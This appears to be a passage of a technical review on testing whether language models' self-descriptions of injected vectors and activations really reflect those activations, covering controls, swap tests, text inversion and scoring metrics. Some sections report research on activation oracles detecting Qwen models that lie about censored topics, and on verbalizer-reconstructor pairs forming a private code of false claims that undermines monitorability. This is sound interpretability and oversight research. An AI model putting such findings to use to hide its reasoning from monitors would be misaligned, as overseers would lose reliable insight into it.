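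A single frozen scale will be wrong for some vectors. The researcher can instead freeze a rule that picks a scale for each vector, as long as the test covers the whole rule, including the grid of scales it chooses from. Reporting the rescored best-of-six result beside the frozen one would show how much a better rule could gain.

The report should also include the results at every setting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) warns that choosing the best strength for each concept on development data can hide how sensitive a method is, even if the final test is fair. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of five sentences a researcher has injected a concept into. It plots accuracy at each model's best layer and strength against a chance level of 20%. That level is right for one setting chosen in advance, but the best of many settings would usually exceed it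 even if the model were guessing.

One useful summary of the curve is the width of its working range, meaning the ratio of the largest to the smallest scale that keeps the hit rate above a chosen share of its peak. For the adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained on capitalised labels, the hit rate stays above four fifths of its peak from scale 1.3 to 3.4, a 2.6-fold range. The threshold is arbitrary, so the researcher should set it before seeing the results.

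The width also needs measuring for each vector, because an average curve can mislead. If half the features work only at scale 1 and the other half only at scale 5, the average looks equally good at both scales, even though no feature works at both. Pepper and colleagues nearly measure this by counting how many of six scales work for each feature, but a count of three doesn't show whether the working scales are next to each other.

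## Controls that show whether the description came from the vector

Even the settings chosen by a fair sweep can produce high-scoring descriptions that don't depend on the vector. The prompt may have supplied the answer, any other vector might have produced it, or the model may have reconstructed the source text and answered from that. A control is an extra run that tests one of these explanations. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which studies moving activations from one language model into another, follows the rule that each control should isolate exactly one rival explanation. The rule suits self-interpretation too, because if a control changes several things at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

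### When the prompt supplies the answer

The simplest control is to repeat the run without the vector, using the same prompt, temperature and number of samples. If the same content appears about as often, the description is not evidence about the vector, even if it is true.

A control run without the vector can either keep the plain placeholder, so that the model explains "X" or whatever token is there, or insert a vector of zeros. If the injection method is replacement, the zeros also remove the placeholder's content at that layer. With norm-matched addition, the zeros change nothing, so the two runs are identical. With an adapter, a zero vector leaves only the learned bias, so the run shows the adapter's default answer.

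The control needs repeated samples because a model can have several default answers. When Pepper and colleagues sampled repeatedly with a zero vector, the Qwen-14B topic adapter wrote about Ebola outbreaks, the extinction of the dinosaurs, Darwin and particle accelerators. A researcher who had seen only the Ebola answer would have had no reason to suspect that a later description of Darwin was also a default. Even if none of ten runs without the vector mentions Darwin, the true rate of such mentions could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If none of a hundred runs mentions him, the limit is 3%.

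Trained verbalizers need this control too. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* (2026) tests the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues published for Qwen3-8B. The oracle answered yes-or-no questions about the attributes of invented people, which another model had learned through fine-tuning. With no activation inserted, it scored 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The original paper reports 69% with activations, but the nine-point difference may not show how much the activations contribute. The post's author warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable and suspects a bug that makes the "no" cases vary between runs. The post's own, much smaller oracle fell to chance without activations, so the questions alone don't always let an oracle do better than guessing.

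In another test, the oracle did better without activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, studied Qwen models that know about topics censored in China but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. They asked the oracle whether the model was hiding something, with three questions on each topic:

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the conversation |
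|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Each cell counts the answers that detected censorship. Nine questions are too few to establish that activations make the oracle worse, but they show that a correct answer here needn't come from the activations. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen, and its weights already contain the censored facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends making a run without activations a standard check.

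#### The relevancy score as a word-by-word control

The relevancy score of Chen and colleagues is a version of this control for individual words, because its baseline is the same prompt with the plain placeholder. Here is an invented example:

| Word | With the vector | Plain placeholder | Relevancy score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| British | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 20 |
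| rock | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| band | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

"Band" scores almost nothing because it is already likely after "rock". The vector may still contain the idea of a band, but this word adds no further evidence. The difference in probability also ranks "rock" above "British", although the vector made "British" 20 times as likely. Multiplying the ratios for each word shows that the whole description in this example is about 74 times as probable with the vector as without it.

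Neither measure can show that this particular vector was needed, because any vector that overwrites the placeholder might make the same words more likely. The next control therefore has to replace the placeholder with a different vector.

### When any vector would do

To test whether a description came from the vector, the researcher inserts random vectors of the same length at the same layer, with the same prompt. If these produce similar descriptions, or descriptions that score just as well, the original description doesn't depend on the vector's content.

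The Pythia study combines such controls, though it measures answers to questions rather than descriptions. The receiving model answered 8.84% of questions correctly with no insertion. Reinserting its own activations gave exactly the same accuracy, so the insertion code itself did no damage. Random vectors of the usual length reduced accuracy to zero, so having the right length is not enough for a vector to work. Giving each question an activation from a different question also damaged accuracy.

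Published self-interpretation experiments rarely report a random-direction control. In the closest example, Watkins sampled random points in GPT-J, and the model often wrote specific definitions for vectors with no known meaning. That result comes from one older model and doesn't provide a baseline for other setups.

Random directions are also a weaker control than real vectors from other features or other texts. The topic vectors that Pepper and colleagues used for Llama lie mostly within about 200 of 4,096 dimensions, whereas a random direction has on average only about 5% of its squared length there. A model might write nonsense for every random direction and the same plausible description for every topic vector. It would then pass the random-direction control even though its descriptions didn't depend on which topic vector was injected.

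One way to run that test is to describe 20 vectors at the same settings, shuffle the descriptions and have a judge match each one to the feature it came from, using the features' activating texts. Random matching gets one right on average, and four or more about 2% of the time. In a swap test, the researcher has to check that each activation is actually replaced with a different one. In the Pythia study, 13 questions had no partner of the same length, so each received its own activation back. The researchers disclosed this, repeated the test on the 383 questions with partners and got the same result.

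*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how well an activation supports them, then swaps the activation while keeping the candidates fixed to see whether the ranking changes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* included a swap test in the rewards for an experimental training stage. The test checked whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. The extra training improved some scores and worsened others.

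Zhao and colleagues report a check that takes less work. They measure the share of outputs that are identical to those for other inputs, which was at most 0.4% for their readers. A high share would be a clear failure, but a low one is weak evidence that the descriptions came from the vectors, because small random differences in wording are enough to make outputs distinct.

Jakkli and colleagues inserted activations from arithmetic problems into their oracle and asked which number the model was about to produce. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was −8369 or 138, and made the same kind of error for 1 + 1. Comparing its answers across problems revealed this failure without any special control. The correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's alternative answers, but Jakkli and colleagues did not test this rigorously.

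Passing a swap test shows that the description depends on the vector, but not that the description is correct. A model that gives each vector its own wrong description would also pass.

### When the model reconstructs the source text

An activation often contains enough information to recover the words around it. If the model can recover "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" from the vector, it can name the currency just as anyone reading the phrase could. When this happens, which is called text inversion, the answer depends on the vector and may be true, but it reveals nothing about the model under study that the input text didn't already reveal. The problem applies to ordinary activations but not to SAE decoder directions, which have no single source text to reconstruct.

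The basic control gives the source text and the question to an ordinary copy of the describing model, with no activation. Li and colleagues did this for their six fact-extraction tasks. The figures are accuracies averaged over the tasks, with source layers 1 to 15 for the methods that use activations:

| What the model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
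| Activations, untrained method | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Source text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model matched or beat both methods on average, even though it tends to write longer answers and the scoring considered only the first 20 tokens. The trained verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only model on two Llama tasks, naming an athlete's sport and position. Still, a high score on tasks like these can't show that a method uses information beyond the input.

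Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer could work by reconstructing the input text, since a good text-only score doesn't prove that it does. They trained models on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from layer-15 activations, then passed the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. The best version averaged about 0.3 from a single token's activation, compared with about 0.1 for the untrained method restricted to the same source layer and one injection layer. It averaged 0.64 from the activations of all tokens, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer at that layer. The activations evidently contain enough of the input for this two-step method to work.

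#### Facts that only one model knows

The describing model can also combine the recovered text with its own knowledge. To separate its knowledge from that of the model under study, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned about them. Averaged over six attributes, the results were:

| Which model had learned the facts | Untrained method | Trained verbalizer |
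|---|---|---|
| Only the model under study | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the describing model | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If the descriptions reflected knowledge in the model under study, accuracy in the last row would be near zero, but it is as high as in the row above. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky, because the last two rows come from a dataset with at most ten possible values per attribute, and the untrained method gets an attempt at every injection layer. But luck can't explain why accuracy didn't fall when the model under study lacked that knowledge.

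Li and colleagues found a similar result in a test with shuffled facts. They gave each invented person attributes that the name might suggest, then shuffled the attributes and trained a model on the shuffled version. When they inserted that model's activations, the descriptions agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones the model had learned.

The zeros in the first row may not hold for every verbalizer. The small oracle in *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* answered 6.8% to 11.5% of open-ended questions about invented people correctly, depending on how the author collected the activations. The design is still useful for any verbalizer, because only the activations can supply facts that the describing model has never seen.

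#### The same tokens in different contexts

A stricter control keeps the nearby text identical and changes only what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one version complete and the other missing key information. They then looked for neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and took activations from them:

| Problem | Tokens at the probed position | Oracle says information is missing |
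|---|---|---|
| Complete | the model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | the model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third rows have identical tokens at the probed position but different contexts, so the activations differ. The oracle classified 53 of the 54 cases the same way in both rows, and it never named the missing information. The difference between 59% and 78% may therefore come from the words at the probed position. This null result is limited because the activations at the chosen layer and tokens might not contain the information.

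In a related experiment, Jakkli and colleagues started from cases where the oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to revise its reasoning. They edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake but kept the probed tokens the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight the new explanation restated a word from just before the probed tokens. Text inversion would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if the nearby word was the actual reason for the revision.

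Other results do suggest that oracles read more than the text at the probed position. The oracle had an F1 score of 0.45 when predicting the previous token of a reasoning trace, compared with 0.20 for a language model given the same tokens as text. It also chose the right reason for a revision from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a text-only model, but there were only 15 questions, so the oracle got just three more right.

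Steering provides the most suggestive evidence. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, weakly enough that another language model found nothing unusual in the steered model's text. The oracle still described the steered model as contemplating the mysteries of the sea. That description couldn't have come from the visible text, but this case involves only one concept and an artificial change to the activations.

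#### How far calibration explains the failures

*Building Better Activation Oracles* replies that the near-chance results on tasks such as sycophancy are largely a matter of calibration, since an oracle that nearly always answers "No" can still rank the cases well. This doesn't fully settle the dispute. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and found only 0.55 to 0.60. The oracle's habit of answering "No" would still have lowered these values if they computed them from the written answers instead of the underlying scores. They also describe a dataset of ten prompts with a hint and ten without, which is too small to distinguish an AUC of 0.60 from either chance or the 0.83 in the reply. Calibration of yes-or-no answers also can't explain why the oracle failed to name the missing information.

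The reply's other point is that a fair comparison must give the oracle enough activations. On a task of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last 50. A text-only Qwen given the full context scored between the two. The paper also reports that better training significantly improved results on a benchmark test that takes identical tokens from different contexts.

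A text-only baseline would be even fairer if it received the same training as the oracle. The researchers ran one early in the project and found similar performance, but they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence.

### When a sample is lucky or habitual

A single sampled description may be right by luck. Consensus sampling reduces this risk by keeping only the answers on which most samples agree. It raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% in the secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Out of 1,000 cases, single answers would give about 466 correct words and 534 wrong ones, while consensus sampling would keep about 183 correct words and 11 wrong ones.

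Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence on the same kind of task, using four oracles built on Qwen and Gemma models. For free-text answers, agreement across twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence, and tuning it required only five labelled secret words. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. Scoring each candidate answer directly was more accurate and separated right from wrong answers better than any other method, but it requires the researcher to list the possible answers in advance.

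Agreement between samples measures how concentrated the model's answers are, whatever the cause. Suppose a verbalizer answers "book" 90% of the time, regardless of the vector. A filter that requires at least eight of ten samples to agree would then accept "book" in 93% of cases. If another vector led the model to the correct word 60% of the time, the filter would accept that word in only 17% of cases. The oracle that answered "10" or "12" to every arithmetic problem would also look consistent.

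Agreement across scales doesn't establish that the description came from the vector, because the prompt and any learned bias stay the same while the scale changes and could produce the agreement themselves. Changing the template removes some of this influence, but the describing model still has the same knowledge and tends to produce the same examples. If several templates all specify that the answer is a currency, agreement that it is a currency is not evidence that this information came from the vector.

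Comparing how often an answer appears for one vector and for others helps show whether the model gives that answer out of habit. If "moon" appears in nine of ten samples for one vector and almost never for 50 others, a habit can't explain it. But if "moon" is just as common for most of the others, the agreement between samples isn't evidence that the description came from this vector. This comparison can reuse the runs from the swap test. Even when the answer is specific to one vector, the vector may have led the model to make the same mistake each time, which only checking the answer against the vector's meaning can reveal.

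### When the description is related but wrong

For SAE features, the check is to compare the description with the texts that activate the feature. Generation scoring, which uses newly written texts, and detection scoring, which uses existing ones, can rank methods differently. These are Pepper and colleagues' results for Llama Scope features, all with the simple scale-and-shift adapter where there is one:

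| Source of the description | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Goodfire features | 47.6% | 0.677 |
| Adapter trained on Llama Scope features | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 39.3% | 0.519 |
| Existing label | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Untrained method | 30.1% | 0.577 |

The topic adapter has a higher hit rate than the untrained method but does worse on detection. The existing labels have the highest F1 and nearly the lowest hit rate.

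Pepper and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a feature's core, the concepts that activate it most strongly, from a periphery of related concepts that activate it less reliably. Suppose three of a feature's ten activating texts are about chess openings and seven are about moves in other board games. In detection scoring, where these are mixed with ten unrelated texts, "chess openings" matches only three of the ten activating texts and gets an F1 of 0.46, while "board games" matches all ten and gets 1. In generation scoring, nearly every text written about chess openings activates the feature, but many texts written about board games don't, because they describe an evening with friends and never mention a move.

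Unrelated non-activating texts also make a vague description look better than it is. If the ten non-activating texts were about board games too, but without any moves, the judge would pick all twenty texts and the F1 for "board games" would fall from 1 to 0.67.

F1 and hit rate can disagree completely. For one feature that Pepper and colleagues selected as an extreme case, the description "Rhetorical questions and statements of disbelief or astonishment" had a perfect F1 and a hit rate of zero, while a description of a pun on "chicken" and "egg" had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100%. Researchers should therefore report both scores for the same description. Otherwise, a method can score well on both measures even if no single description does.

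Each score also needs its own swap control. A feature that activates on most conversations will give almost any description a high hit rate, particularly when any nonzero activation counts. Scoring descriptions of other features against this one would show its base rate. Both scores depend only on when the feature activates, so neither tests what it does to the model's output.

Comparing a description with an existing label is quicker, but mistakes in the label carry over into the result. In the Goodfire SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues found 30 features out of 4,541 for which no paraphrase of the existing label got a hit in ten texts, while at least one adapter description hit every time. In Llama Scope, they found 87 out of 3,243. Under a test based on agreement, those better descriptions would probably count as wrong, and a verbalizer would score well for repeating a mistake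 it had learned from the labels.

#### Accurate reconstruction from false claims

An ordinary activation has no set of activating texts to check its description against. A natural language autoencoder instead tests the description by having a second model reconstruct the activation from it. But the reconstruction can be good even if the description's claims are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which an autoencoder started out producing implausible claims. After training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the standard version. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

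The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, so they can develop a private code in which a false phrase reliably stands for some property of the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for this by reversing individual claims in the description and measuring how much each reversal worsens the reconstruction. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the reconstructor uses the claim, but whether the claim is true needs a separate check. The paper also replaces the reconstructor with an independent evaluator. If a false claim helps only the original reconstructor, its wording is a private code.
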